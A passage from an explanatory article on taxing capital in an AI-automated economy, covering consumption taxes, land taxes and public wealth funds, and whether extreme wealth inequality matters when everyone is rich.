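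People would evade a very high consumption tax, buy on the black market, or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that the government should also tax the return on capital when such problems limit the consumption tax, and leave it untaxed otherwise. They would also tax final uses of AI, such as a household's robot services, but not the robots that a company uses in production.

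In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added a note accepting that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally, causes no inefficiency in an economy with capital-driven growth. But wealth would still concentrate. In the earlier example, thrifty owners spend 2 percent of their wealth a year and the spenders 8 percent. A consumption tax that doubled prices would take 1 percent of the thrifty owners' wealth each year and 4 percent of the spenders', so the owners whose fortunes grow fastest would pay the smallest share of their wealth. Trammell and Patel therefore want taxes that take a larger share of larger fortunes. They also worry that if the rich expect a progressive consumption tax to change, they will put off spending until it is lower.

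Mowshowitz also warns that the line between investing and consuming may blur. An owner who builds data centers for the influence they bring would pay no consumption tax, and AIs that own capital might never consume anything the government could tax. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AIs' capital directly, setting the rate much as a forester decides how many trees to cut each year. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If the capital earned 20 percent, it would still grow by about 16 percent a year after the tax, so people would receive an income but AIs would still own more and more.

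### Land, public funds and private markets

A tax on land can't drive the land abroad or reduce the amount of it, but the revenue it can raise is limited. No one would own a field if the yearly tax were higher than the rent, so taxes on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income. Including urban land would raise that limit as long as people and businesses still pay to be near one another.

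Five percent of output could support people comfortably in a very rich economy. If output per person were ten times today's, it would give everyone half of today's average output. But the tax would leave fortunes in other kinds of capital untouched. Korinek and Lockwood would extend the same principle to radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly profits, though governments have trouble separating such income from an ordinary return.

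Public ownership gives everyone a share of the return on capital. In Piketty's plan, governments and the World Sovereign Fund would own 30 percent of all wealth by 2100, up from 13 percent now and about the same as governments owned in 1970. Norway's government already owns 60 percent of its country's wealth.

To maintain its share of capital, a public fund can spend only r − g of its value each year, because it has to reinvest enough to grow as fast as the economy. If r is 20 percent and g is 15 percent, a fund with a tenth of all capital can pay out 2.5 percent of national income a year. If it spent its whole return, its share of capital would halve in less than five years. A fund would therefore have to own much more than a tenth of all capital to become most people's main source of income.

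Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case, in which the state owns everything. They don't think this would require central planning, since AI entrepreneurs could compete and respond to prices. State ownership could also be more efficient if large investments earn higher returns. But they prefer to redistribute capital, because they see spreading power as the main reason to keep private property after full automation.

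They also want to give small savers better returns. Governments could let banks invest deposits more freely, and could make it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public or put higher taxes on firms that stay private. Like index funds, these measures would narrow the gap in returns but would not help people who have no savings.

### If everyone is rich

The choice among these taxes depends on what is wrong with inequality in a rich economy. Mowshowitz asks why it should matter that one man has a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns the Andromeda galaxy. He reports that Patel finds it hard to justify Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies, even if everyone else has a real income of $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would gladly accept that world if it were politically stable. Thompson has also questioned why relative wealth should matter when everyone is so rich.

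If the goal is to make everyone comfortable, the taxes could be small. If output per person were a hundred times today's level, 1 percent of it would give everyone today's average. Mowshowitz also cites a meta-analysis in *Nature* that found economic inequality is not associated with poorer well-being or mental health. That finding comes from today's societies, so it is weak evidence about a world in which a few families own nearly everything.

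Mowshowitz takes seriously the counterargument that wealth becomes power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires didn't tilt elections, pay for pardons or buy news media to promote their views. Graham still thinks this is rare but no longer says it never happens. Schneier and Sanders (2026) worry in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* that the fight over data centers distracts people from the power and political influence of AI companies. Piketty told Ara that a real democracy needs the poorer half of the population to own much more than it does now.

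The California campaign shows how cheap political influence can be for the very rich. One resident with about $7.6 billion would have owed as much under Proposition 40 as its opponents spent to defeat it. The money may not have decided the result, since Newsom and other prominent Democrats also opposed the tax. But owners of much larger fortunes would have even more to gain from such spending.

If power is the problem, a consumption tax is a poor remedy because it doesn't change who controls capital. Piketty's plan to collect the tax in shares would directly reduce current shareholders' control, but it would give that power to whoever runs the fund. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay added that extreme inequality also endangers the rich, because people with no stake in the system stop supporting the laws that protect property.
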